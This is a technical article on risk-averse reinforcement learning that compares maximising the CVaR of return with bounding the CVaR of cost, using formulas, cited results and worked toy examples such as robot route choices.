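# Risk-averse reinforcement learning: maximising the CVaR of return versus bounding the CVaR of cost

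## What is CVaR, and what are the two problems?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step until the episode ends, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The usual aim is to maximise the average total reward per episode, but this average can be high even if a few episodes go terribly. For example, a delivery robot that saves two seconds on 999 trips and drives down a staircase on the thousandth can still have a better average than a slower robot that avoids the staircase, if the designer's penalty for the staircase is small enough.

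Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) summarises those bad episodes as the average outcome over the worst fraction of all episodes, say the worst tenth. Researchers have used it in reinforcement learning in two ways. Some train the agent to maximise the CVaR of its total reward. Others keep the average reward as the goal, record unwanted events in a separate signal called the cost, and require the CVaR of that cost to stay within a budget. These are different optimisation problems and can lead to very different behaviour.

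### Policies, returns and costs

Both problems use a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The return $R$ is the total reward of one episode.

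The starting state, the environment and often the policy itself are random, so the same policy produces different returns on different runs. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a distribution of returns. Ordinary reinforcement learning ranks policies by the mean of that distribution.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c_t$, which is never negative, and a limit on it. Over an episode of $T$ steps the two totals are

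$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t, \qquad C=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t .$$

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses typical examples from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the navigation tasks, the cost at each step is the number of safety violations. In the running tasks, it is one if the robot exceeds a speed limit and zero otherwise. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps and the budget is 25 per episode, so a running robot may exceed the speed limit for 25 steps out of 1,000.

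Many papers also discount, multiplying the reward or cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below one. This is mathematically convenient, but it is a problem for safety because later harm gets less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 900 has about a ten-thousandth of the weight of one at the start. Tetteh and Fleming's implementations discount when training their value estimates but use undiscounted totals for evaluation.

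### VaR and CVaR

Take cost first, where high is bad, and fix a tail fraction $\alpha$, for instance 0.1. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the quantile at which the worst $\alpha$ of outcomes begins:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{z : P(C\le z)\ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

CVaR averages the outcomes in that tail. Writing $q_u$ for the $u$-quantile,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac1\alpha\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q_u(C)\,du .$$

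For return, low is bad, so VaR is the $\alpha$-quantile and the average runs over the other end of the distribution:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac1\alpha\int_{0}^{\alpha} q_u(R)\,du .$$

The CVaR of a return $R$ is minus the CVaR of the cost $-R$. A good policy has a high CVaR of return or a low CVaR of cost.

Tetteh and Fleming give an example in which a policy incurs cost 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and cost 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, but its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 100, because the ten bad episodes are exactly the worst tenth. If the budget is 25, the policy meets a limit on mean cost, but its CVaR is four times the budget. The policy would also meet a limit on VaR, which is 0 at the same level because 90% of episodes have cost 0.

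Costs in reinforcement learning are often counts, so a single value can have positive probability, which mathematicians call an atom. With atoms, CVaR can differ from the mean of everything beyond VaR, which is how people often describe it. With $\alpha=0.2$ in the example, VaR is still 0. Averaging all outcomes at or above 0 gives the plain mean, 10, and averaging those strictly above 0 gives 100. The worst fifth of episodes consists of the ten at 100 plus ten of the ninety at 0, and its average is 50. The integral gives this value because it includes only the part of the atom that falls in the worst fifth. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, show the same splitting with six equally likely losses and a tail of 5/12. The two largest losses are included in full and half of the third largest is included,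 so the weights are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

Atoms also cause trouble when estimating VaR. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that the average of the worst $\alpha$ share of a sample converges to the true CVaR as the sample grows. The sample quantile, however, may not converge when the true quantile is not unique. For the 90/10 policy at $\alpha=0.1$, the estimated VaR keeps jumping between 0 and 100 however many episodes one runs, while the estimated CVaR converges to 100.

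The original papers use different conventions for CVaR. Most of the finance literature uses a confidence level, so "95% CVaR" is the average of the worst 5%, or $\alpha=0.05$ with $\alpha$ as the tail fraction. Some papers flip the sign of returns so that risk is a positive loss. "Expected shortfall" and "average value-at-risk" are other names for CVaR, and Acerbi and Tasche prove the equivalence for expected shortfall.

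### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definition above is awkward to optimise, because one has to know the quantile before one can average beyond it, and the quantile moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way around this. Write $(x)^+$ for $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{s}\Big\{s+\frac1\alpha\,E\big[(C-s)^+\big]\Big\},$$

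$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{s}\Big\{s-\frac1\alpha\,E\big[(s-R)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

The extra number $s$ is the threshold variable. In the cost version, when $s$ rises by a small amount, the first term grows by that amount and the second shrinks by $P(C>s)/\alpha$ times that amount. The two changes cancel, and the sum reaches its minimum, when a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes has cost above $s$, which makes $s$ the VaR. The second term is then the average amount by which costs in the tail exceed $s$, so adding $s$ gives the average cost in the tail, which is the CVaR. If the cost distribution has atoms, there may be no $s$ with exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes above it, but the minimum still equals the CVaR.

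The 90/10 policy can serve as a check. At $\alpha=0.2$ and $s$ between 0 and 100, the expression is $s+5\times0.1\times(100-s)=50+s/2$, which has its minimum, 50, at $s=0$. At $\alpha=0.1$ it is $s+(100-s)=100$, so every $s$ in that range minimises it. This is the non-unique quantile again, and VaR is the smallest of these minimisers, as Rockafellar and Uryasev's theorem states. Their 1999 proof assumes a continuous distribution. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to discrete ones.

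The 1999 paper also proves that minimising CVaR over decisions gives the same answer as minimising the bracketed expression over decisions and $s$ together. This makes the formula very useful because, for any fixed $s$, the remaining problem involves only an ordinary expectation, which many methods can handle. The return version works the same way. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), for example, builds its value function from the expected shortfall below a threshold.

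Rockafellar and Uryasev show that if the loss is convex in the decision, the joint problem over decisions and thresholds is also convex, so every local minimum is global. A portfolio meets this condition because its loss is linear in the holdings. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy changes the probabilities of outcomes, so the joint problem over policies and thresholds is generally not convex.

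### Why CVaR displaced VaR

VaR was the established measure in finance, and it is intuitive to interpret as a loss that is rarely exceeded. Its standing suffered after Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. An outcome that is never worse should not count as riskier. Adding a sure gain should lower the risk by exactly that gain. Doubling a position should double its risk. Finally, the risk of two positions together should not exceed the sum of their separate risks, a property called subadditivity, which VaR fails to satisfy.

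In a numerical version of Acerbi and Tasche's counterexample, two bonds each lose 100 with probability 0.04, and never both at once. At $\alpha=0.05$ each bond alone has a VaR of 0, because it loses nothing with probability 0.96. Held together they lose 100 with probability 0.08, so their VaR is 100. CVaR is 80 for each bond and 100 for the pair, which is below the sum of 160, as coherence requires. The naive average of outcomes at or beyond VaR fails this test too, since it is 4 for each bond and 100 for the pair. CVaR would therefore not be coherent without the careful treatment of atoms in its definition.

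For a sequential decision-maker, the more important defect of VaR is probably that it does not depend on how large the costs in the tail are. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, give the example of a choice between a certain cost of 0.5 and a coin flip between costs of 0 and 2. At $\alpha=0.5$, the VaR is 0 for the coin flip and 0.5 for the certain cost, so minimising VaR means choosing the coin flip. The CVaR is 2 for the coin flip and 0.5 for the certain cost. If the 2 were replaced with 2,000, the VaR of the coin flip would still be 0.

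In reinforcement learning, subadditivity is a weaker reason to use CVaR than its sensitivity to how bad the worst outcomes are and the threshold formula that makes it tractable. Subadditivity matters less here than in banking because an agent seldom has to merge two portfolios. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, overstated the case against non-coherent risk measures when they called them "as useless and dangerous as speaking of non-coherent measures of temperature". Sarykalin and colleagues, one of whom invented the CVaR formula, point out that VaR estimates are statistically more stable, and that CVaR can do worse on new data if the model of the extreme tail is wrong.

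### The ordinary constraint, on expected cost

Most constrained reinforcement learning does not use CVaR at all. It limits the mean:

$$\max_\pi\; E[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E[C]\le d .$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of the most popular formulations and give a practical reason for it. Expected cost has the same additive structure as expected return, so one can fold the two into a single reward. The tool for this is the Lagrangian,

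$$L(\pi,\lambda)=E[R]-\lambda\,\big(E[C]-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. If reward and cost use the same discount, maximising $L$ for a fixed $\lambda$ means solving an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$. A learning algorithm improves the policy at the current $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$ if the mean cost is above $d$, lowers it if the mean cost is below $d$, and repeats.

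For each $\lambda$, the best achievable value of $L$ is an upper bound on what the constrained problem can reach. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ with the lowest such bound. In non-convex problems, the lowest bound is usually above the true optimum, and the difference is called the duality gap. Constrained reinforcement learning is non-convex in the policy, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that its gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy satisfies the constraint with strict inequality.

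The proof replaces the policy with its occupation measure, the discounted frequency with which the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Expected return and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies. The set of achievable frequencies is convex, so for any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, some policy achieves that average, and its expected return and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the budget, which together with Slater's condition implies that the duality gap is zero. Paternain and colleagues add that the gap is close to zero when the policy is a sufficiently flexible neural network.

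A toy case illustrates the theorem. At the start of each episode, an agent chooses between a slow route, with return 0 and cost 0, and a fast route, with return 10 and cost 50. The budget for average cost is 25. The best policy takes the fast route half the time, for an average return of 5 and an average cost of exactly 25. With a multiplier of $\lambda=0.2$, both routes score 0 after subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost from the return, and the dual value is also 5. But always taking the fast route then maximises the Lagrangian too, and it breaks the budget. The theorem guarantees that the two optimal values are equal, not that every policy found with the right multiplier stays within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming also caution that, with neural networks, the Lagrangian does not guarantee even the mean constraint.

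### The two tail problems

The first problem puts CVaR in place of the mean in the objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R).$$

The second leaves the objective alone and puts CVaR in the constraint, with $d$ now a tail budget:

$$\max_\pi\; E[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d .$$

We call the two problems the CVaR objective and the CVaR constraint. In both, $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. At $\alpha=1$, the tail is the entire distribution, so both reduce to the ordinary expected-value problems. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the objective approaches the worst possible return, and the constraint comes close to requiring that practically every episode's cost stay within $d$. For values in between, single episodes can exceed the budget $d$ under the CVaR constraint, as long as the average cost over the tail does not.

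Suppose the agent in the toy case takes the fast route with probability $p$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR of cost is $500p$ when $p$ is below 0.1, and 50 otherwise. A CVaR constraint with a budget of 25 therefore allows the fast route in one episode out of twenty, and the average return drops from 5 to 0.5. The example also shows why the zero-gap proof does not carry over, because CVaR is not linear in visit frequencies and a problem with a tail constraint can have a duality gap. An agent that maximises the CVaR of return on the same two routes always takes the fast one, because its worst return is 10 and the cost is not part of the problem.

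That last result does not arise from one form being more cautious than the other. The two problems differ both in whether CVaR is applied to return or cost and in whether it appears in the objective or the constraint. Varying these two choices separately gives four problems.

| Tail measure on | In the objective | In the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Return | maximise CVaR of return | maximise expected return, with CVaR of return above a floor |
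| Cost | minimise CVaR of cost | maximise expected return, with CVaR of cost at most $d$ |

All four combinations of return or cost with objective or constraint occur. Bäuerle and Ott minimise the CVaR of cost, but cost is the only signal in their model, so their problem is the CVaR objective with the sign reversed. If there were a separate reward, minimising the tail of cost alone would usually produce an agent that does nothing. A floor on the tail of return is familiar from finance, where *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (2002) maximises expected returns under CVaR constraints. An objective and a constraint that use the same quantity can sometimes lead to the same policy, but there is no general reason why they should when one uses return and the other uses cost. Maximising the CVaR of return accounts for collisions only if the designer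 has included them in the reward, and bounding the CVaR of cost does nothing to prevent rare episodes in which the agent harms nobody but achieves nothing.

The threshold formula applies to both problems. In the constrained problem, it replaces the condition that the CVaR of cost is at most $d$ with the requirement that some $s$ satisfies $s+\frac1\alpha E[(C-s)^+]\le d$. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) prove in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* that the two conditions are equivalent. The left-hand side is an upper bound on CVaR for every $s$, so a policy is safe if any $s$ satisfies the inequality. Conversely, if a policy is safe, setting $s$ to its VaR satisfies the inequality.

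Both problems also apply CVaR once, to the total over the whole episode. This is called static CVaR, whereas nested CVaR applies the measure at every step. Static CVaR is easier to interpret but harder to compute. Standard methods for MDPs rely on the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that the static CVaR of return has no such recursion on the original states, because it depends on the entire trajectory.

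### How the two problems arose

Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2000 paper was about hedging portfolios, with decisions made only once. In sequential problems, CVaR was used as an objective before it was used as a constraint. Boda and Filar studied CVaR in MDPs in 2006, and in 2011 Bäuerle and Ott showed how to reduce minimising CVaR to solving an ordinary MDP with a larger state.

The constraint form came later. Chow and colleagues could name only a few earlier treatments of risk-constrained problems, among them Chow and Pavone in 2013 and Borkar and Jain in 2014. Chow and Ghavamzadeh published first results in 2014. In the longer 2015 paper, Chow and colleagues generalised these into learning algorithms that adjust the policy, the threshold and the multiplier together, and proved that the algorithms converge to locally optimal policies. They tested the algorithms on an optimal stopping problem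 and on online advertising, where they aimed to keep worst-case revenue above a company's yearly target.

Researchers are working on both problems in 2026. Muni and colleagues maximise the CVaR of return. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) bounds the CVaR of an episode's undiscounted cost, and discounts only in the component that estimates future cost. Tetteh and Fleming observe that most safe reinforcement learning methods still constrain the mean cost.

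## When do the two forms choose the same policy?

A CVaR objective and a CVaR constraint can choose different policies because one uses return and the other uses cost. To see what else separates them, let the cost of an episode be $C=M-R$, where $R$ is its return and $M$ is the highest possible return, so that cost is never negative. The CVaR of cost then equals $M$ minus the CVaR of return, so requiring the CVaR of cost to be at most $d$ is the same as requiring the CVaR of return to be at least $M-d$. Both problems now depend on the CVaR of return, but they can still choose different policies.

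### Four ways to combine the mean and the tail

A designer who cares about both the mean and the CVaR of return can write the problem in four ways.

- **CVaR objective:** maximise $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)$.
- **CVaR floor:** maximise $E[R]$ subject to $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)\ge c$.
- **Mean floor:** maximise $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)$ subject to $E[R]\ge m$.
- **Weighted sum:** maximise $E[R]+w\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)$ for some weight $w\ge 0$.

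The CVaR objective is an extreme case of each of the others. It results from raising the floor $c$ to the highest CVaR that any policy can reach, setting $m$ so low that it excludes nothing, or making $w$ very large. The objective and the constraint therefore choose the same policy, except for ties, when $c$ is as high as it can go.

The two forms can choose different policies when several policies tie for the best CVaR. Suppose one policy always returns 5, and another returns 5 in the worst tenth of episodes and 50 in the rest. At $\alpha=0.1$ both have a CVaR of 5, so the CVaR objective ranks them equally, while maximising the mean subject to a CVaR floor of 5 selects the second. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) shows that such ties occur in sequential problems and proposes choosing the policy with the best mean among those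 with the best CVaR. In four test domains, including a road network with journey times simulated from traffic-sensor data, this method reached the optimal CVaR with a better mean than the leading earlier method. The researchers prefer it to a weighted sum, which can sacrifice CVaR for the mean, and to a floor, because a designer may set one that no policy can meet or that gives the wrong degree of caution.

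With any lower floor, the agent can accept a worse tail in exchange for a better mean. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a maze that illustrates this. Each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives 10, but one square on the shortest path adds noise with a standard deviation of 30 to the reward. The shortest path has a slightly higher expected return than a detour around that square, but a much worse tail. For small $\alpha$, maximising CVaR always leads to the detour. Under a CVaR floor $c$, the agent takes the shortest path if $c$ is low enough.

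### The theorem for portfolios

In finance, people often treat the last three formulations as interchangeable. The justification is a theorem that Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev proved in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*. It concerns the efficient frontier, which consists of the decisions whose mean one cannot raise without lowering their CVaR. The theorem has these conditions:

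- The set of allowed decisions is convex, so any weighted average of two allowed decisions is also allowed.
- The mean return is a concave function of the decision.
- The CVaR of loss is a convex function of the decision, which is the same as the CVaR of return being concave.
- Some decision satisfies the floor with room to spare.

Then the CVaR floor, the mean floor and the weighted sum all trace the same efficient frontier as $c$, $m$ and $w$ vary.

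Portfolios meet these conditions. An investor can split money between two portfolios, the mean return is linear in the holdings, and, because of diversification, the CVaR of the combination is at least the weighted average of the separate CVaRs. *Basic CVaR Optimization Problem, Beyond Black-Litterman* (2011), a case study on Uryasev's website, gives three equivalent programs for generating the frontier. One replaces the mean floor with a penalty on any shortfall from the target mean, so it still has a solution when no portfolio can reach the target.

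Part of the theorem holds without convexity. Suppose a decision has the highest mean among all those with a CVaR of at least $c$. Any decision with a better CVaR and at least the same mean would also satisfy the floor, so its mean could only be equal. If there are no such ties, the original decision also has the highest CVaR among those with at least its mean. The CVaR floor and the mean floor therefore give the same frontier for portfolios, policies or any other kind of decision.

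Maximising a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR can reach every point on the frontier only if the frontier is convex, meaning that it bulges outward with no dents. On a plot of all decisions, with the mean on one axis and CVaR on the other, maximising the sum means sliding a straight line outward until it is about to leave the last point behind. The weight $w$ sets the line's slope. Every point on a convex frontier is the last one for some slope, but the line never stops at points inside a dent. Portfolio frontiers have no dents, because combining the portfolios on either side of a dent would give one that fills it.

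The theorem can hold when decisions are sequential, so its failure in reinforcement learning has another cause. Li and Xu (2013), in *Optimal Dynamic Portfolio with Mean-CVaR Criterion*, study an investor who trades continuously until a final date, and cite the theorem when they use one name for both the CVaR-floor and the mean-floor problem. They assume a complete market, where trading can reproduce any final payoff that the starting capital can pay for. The affordable payoffs form a convex set, so the investor can still combine them as if they were assets.

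Their solution also shows how much the pure CVaR objective can differ from the other three formulations. Without a floor on the mean, the investor's optimal final wealth takes only two values, the lowest permitted and one higher value. With a binding floor and an upper limit on wealth, it takes three values in the most important case, because the investor also aims for the upper limit in some states of the market. With a binding floor but no upper limit, there is usually no optimal portfolio, only a sequence of portfolios whose CVaR approaches the best value.

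### Why policies are different

An investor can blend two assets by holding some of each, which averages their outcomes. An agent at a fork in the road can only mix its two options, for example by going left in 20% of episodes and right in the other 80%, which averages the probabilities of the outcomes. Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, describe mixing as an extra coin toss, which adds a source of risk, whereas blending spreads risk.

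The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula makes this precise. For a return distribution $\mu$, let $g_s(\mu)$ stand for $s-\frac1\alpha E_\mu[(s-R)^+]$, the expression whose maximum over $s$ is the CVaR. If the agent follows a policy with return distribution $\mu$ with probability $p$, and otherwise one with distribution $\nu$, any expectation under the mixture is the weighted average of the two expectations. Therefore

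$$g_s\big(p\mu+(1-p)\nu\big)=p\,g_s(\mu)+(1-p)\,g_s(\nu)\le p\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu)+(1-p)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\nu).$$

This holds for every $s$, including the best one for the mixture. The CVaR of a mixture is thus at most the weighted average of the CVaRs, with equality if the same threshold is optimal for both policies. In other words, CVaR of return is convex in the distribution, which is the opposite of what the portfolio theorem needs. Acciaio and Svindland put the two effects in one chain. For returns $X$ and $Y$ with distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, it reads

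$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(pX+(1-p)Y\big)\;\ge\; p\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)+(1-p)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y)\;\ge\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(p\mu+(1-p)\nu\big).$$

Replacing CVaR with another risk measure would not help. Acciaio and Svindland prove that, under mild technical conditions, the only convex risk measure for which mixing never adds risk is the expected loss, which is risk-neutral.

The theorem can fail even in a one-step problem. Suppose an agent chooses among three options, A, B and D, with $\alpha=0.1$. The last two rows of the table combine A and D in the same proportions, once by blending and once by mixing.

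| Option | Payoff | Mean | CVaR | Mean + CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 20 with equal chance | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 3 with chance 0.1, otherwise 6.33 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| D | always 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Blend: 20% A, 80% D | 4 or 8 with equal chance | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Mix: A in 20% of episodes, D in the rest | 0, 5 or 20 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The CVaR objective selects D. A CVaR floor of 3 rules out A, and B has a higher mean than D, so B is the best single option under the constraint. Mixing options does not improve on B. If the agent takes A with probability $p$ and D otherwise, the CVaR is $5-25p$ for $p$ up to 0.2, because each extra zero displaces a 5 from the worst tenth. The floor then limits $p$ to 0.08 and the mean to 5.4, which is below B's. Adding a little A to B lowers the mean overall, because each percentage point of A requires 11.5 percentage points of D to bring the CVaR back up to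 3. The CVaR objective and the CVaR constraint therefore choose different policies even with the same signal and the same $\alpha$.

A mean floor of 6 also leads to B, but no weight makes the weighted sum choose B. B scores $6+3w$ and D scores $5+5w$, so B beats D only for $w$ below 0.5. A scores 10, so B beats A only for $w$ above 1.33, and no weight meets both conditions. As the weight rises, the best option switches from A to D at $w=1$, where B is one point behind both. Mixing policies does not help, because a mixture scores at most the weighted average of its parts' scores and so cannot beat the best of them.

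If A and D were assets, it would not matter that the weighted sum never selects B, because an investor could hold a 20/80 blend of them with the same mean as B and a CVaR of 4 instead of 3. The agent cannot make that blend, so B is the best it can do. This matters in practice because, as Luo and colleagues note, some reinforcement-learning methods optimise CVaR plus the mean, which is a different problem from either the pure objective or the constraint. A designer who tunes the weight in such a method and sees the agent jump from a very risky policy to a very cautious one may conclude that there is no policy in between, when there is one that the method cannot find.

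The problem comes from letting the threshold vary. In the lecture slides *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)*, Uryasev reports a result by Testuri and Uryasev that a decision that is optimal under a CVaR constraint is also optimal under a limit on the average shortfall below some fixed threshold. For B that threshold can be 3. B and D never fall below 3, while A falls short of it by 1.5 on average. If the agent maximises the mean minus $v$ times this shortfall, A scores $10-1.5v$, B scores 6 and D scores 5, so the agent chooses B for any $v$ above 2.67. A weight that selects B therefore exists, but using it requires knowing the right threshold in advance.

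The two forms also differ in their use of randomness, because CVaR is convex under mixing. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019) show in *"Dice"-sion Making Under Uncertainty* that a decision-maker gains nothing by randomising if a mixture is never less risky than the safer of its parts. CVaR satisfies this condition, so an agent with a CVaR objective never needs to randomise between policies, but an agent with a CVaR floor may need to. For example, if B were not available, the best policy under the floor of 3 would take A in 8% of episodes, for a mean of 5.4 instead of the 5 from always taking D.

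However, randomising between two policies that both meet the floor may produce a policy that does not. Suppose an option F pays 0 with probability 0.08 and 20 otherwise. Its CVaR is 4, because the worst tenth of its outcomes is mostly zeros but includes some 20s. D has a CVaR of 5. A fair coin toss between F and D has a CVaR of only 3, because its worst tenth contains zeros and 5s but no 20s. The coin toss therefore violates a floor of 4, which F and D each meet.

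The set of acceptable policies is not convex, because a CVaR floor requires $g_s\ge c$ to hold only for *some* threshold, and different policies can satisfy it with different thresholds. Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, avoid this problem with a stricter constraint, which requires the expected shortfall of the long-run distribution of a per-step reward to be no worse than a benchmark's at *every* threshold in a range. Each of these requirements is linear in the occupation measure, so together they define a convex set, and the problem becomes a linear program. They mention earlier work arguing that such convex methods do not apply to MDPs with a constraint on the CVaR of total cost.

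In practice, the difference between the formulations depends on how risk is spread over an episode. Suppose the agent chooses between A, B and D in 100 independent rounds, each for a hundredth of the stakes. Always choosing A still gives a mean of 10, but the standard deviation of the total falls from 10 to 1, and the CVaR rises from 0 to about 8.2. A now has a higher mean and a higher CVaR than B and D, so the four formulations no longer conflict over these three options. Taking many small independent gambles diversifies the agent's risk over time. The formulations are more likely to diverge when a single event decides the episode, such as a robot falling down the stairs.

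### When cost is a separate signal

So far one number has measured both success and harm. When return and cost are measured separately, the two forms' choices can differ much more. Suppose a delivery robot can go through a corridor or a loading bay. In the corridor it always delivers on time, for a return of 10, but in a tenth of episodes it runs into people, for a cost of 100. In the loading bay it never hits anyone, but in a tenth of episodes the way is blocked and the return is 0 instead of 10. At $\alpha=0.1$ the routes compare as follows.

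| Route | Mean return | CVaR of return | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Loading bay | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The corridor has the best possible return tail but a very bad cost tail. Under the CVaR objective, the robot always takes it. Under the constraint, with a tail budget of 25, the robot can take the corridor in at most a quarter of episodes, for a mean return of 9.25. The two policies differ even more when both forms are made more cautious. At $\alpha=0.01$, the constraint allows the corridor in one episode out of forty, while the robot still takes it every time under the CVaR objective.

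The cost can be folded into the reward, as the Lagrangian does, but with a fixed weight $\kappa$, so that the agent receives $r-\kappa c$ at each step. The best policy under the tail budget, which takes the corridor a quarter of the time, then at best ties with other policies, whatever the value of $\kappa$. Whether the robot maximises the mean or the CVaR of the folded return, it prefers the loading bay if $\kappa$ is above 0.1 and the corridor if $\kappa$ is below 0.1. At exactly 0.1, a collision lowers the folded return from 10 to 0, and the two routes have identical distributions of folded return. No objective that uses only the folded return can then distinguish a collision from a blocked loading bay.

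As the toy case of the slow and fast routes showed, when the limit is on mean cost, even the optimal multiplier may only produce a tie between policies. *ReLOAD* (2023), which presents an algorithm for CMDPs, calls reliance on such multipliers the "scalarization fallacy", because the constrained problem may need a random policy, while an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimum. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a simple problem in which no linear combination of rewards can induce the desired policy, and they solve it by adding the multipliers to the agent's state. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), on training agents to solve a task in diverse ways, adds that someone has to tune a fixed weight by hand, while a constrained method adapts the weight during training.

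Folding the cost into the return can fail under a tail constraint even when the best policy is deterministic. If options A, B and D from the earlier example have cost $C=20-R$, the CVaR of cost is 20 for A, 17 for B and 15 for D, so a tail budget of 17 selects B. The folded return is $R-\kappa(20-R)=(1+\kappa)R-20\kappa$, which ranks the options as $R$ does. For every penalty weight $\kappa\ge 0$, maximising its mean selects A and maximising its CVaR selects D, and B does not tie in either case.

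Folding the cost into the reward works better when the limit is extreme. *ReLOAD* notes that when a limit is close to the highest or lowest value any policy can reach, one of the signals dominates, and an ordinary MDP with that signal as its reward has nearly the same solution. A budget of 0 requires the robot to use the loading bay every time, and a budget of 100 allows it to use the corridor every time. A fixed penalty can produce either policy.

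Maximising the CVaR of the folded return also gives an indirect guarantee on cost, provided that returns cannot exceed some $M$. The folded return is then never more than $M-\kappa C$, so if its CVaR is $v$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le\frac{M-v}{\kappa}.$$

With $M=10$ and $\kappa=1$, the loading bay has $v=0$, and the bound on its CVaR of cost is 10, well within the budget of 25. But the bound allows for all the lost return being harm, so it can be very loose when $\kappa$ is small. At $\kappa=0.1$ it is 100 for both routes, which is exact for the corridor but far too high for the loading bay.

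## What does each form assume about acceptable risk?

A penalty weight such as $\kappa$ is the amount of return the designer would give up to avoid one unit of harm. The CVaR objective and the CVaR constraint have no such weight, but each still implies how much risk is worth taking, depending on the few numbers the designer supplies.

### What the designer supplies

Given a reward, the CVaR objective needs only the tail fraction $\alpha$. The constraint needs $\alpha$, a cost signal and a tail budget $d$. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, the designer also chooses a separate discount factor for the cost. The survey covers quite different ways to define harm as well, such as the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or a limit on cost at every step.

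In the objective, $\alpha$ alone determines every trade-off between bad and good episodes. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and the agent must choose between a sure return of 5 and a lottery that pays 4.9 in the worst tenth of episodes and 1,000 in the rest. The lottery has a mean of about 900, but its CVaR is 4.9, so the sure 5 ranks higher. Replacing the 1,000 with a million would not change the ranking, because CVaR averages only the worst tenth of outcomes. A small change in $\alpha$ would, however. At $\alpha=0.101$, the tail includes some of the 1,000s, and the lottery's CVaR jumps to about 14.8. If the probability of failure is close to $\alpha$, a small error in either can reverse the agent's choice.

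The constraint has different weaknesses. With a budget of 25, a policy with a tail cost of 25.1 ranks below one with a tail cost of 25, even if the first policy's mean return is a thousand times higher. Once a policy is within the budget, further safety has no value, so tail costs of 0 and 25 are equally good. If a higher tail cost brings any extra return, the agent will use the whole budget. A designer who considers 25 barely tolerable and would much prefer 0 also needs to penalise cost in the reward.

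The constraint also implies a penalty on harm, but the size of the penalty varies with the environment. In the earlier example of the corridor and the loading bay, each extra unit of tail budget lets the robot use the corridor in one more episode per hundred, which raises the mean return by 0.01. If the loading bay were blocked in half of all episodes instead of a tenth, the same unit would raise it by 0.05. The robot would use the corridor a quarter of the time in both cases. With a fixed penalty of 0.03 per unit of tail cost, it would never use the corridor in the first case and always use it in the second. A budget therefore makes sense when the tolerable harm is fixed, for instance by law, and a fixed penalty makes sense when enough benefit can justify more harm.

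### When no policy is safe enough

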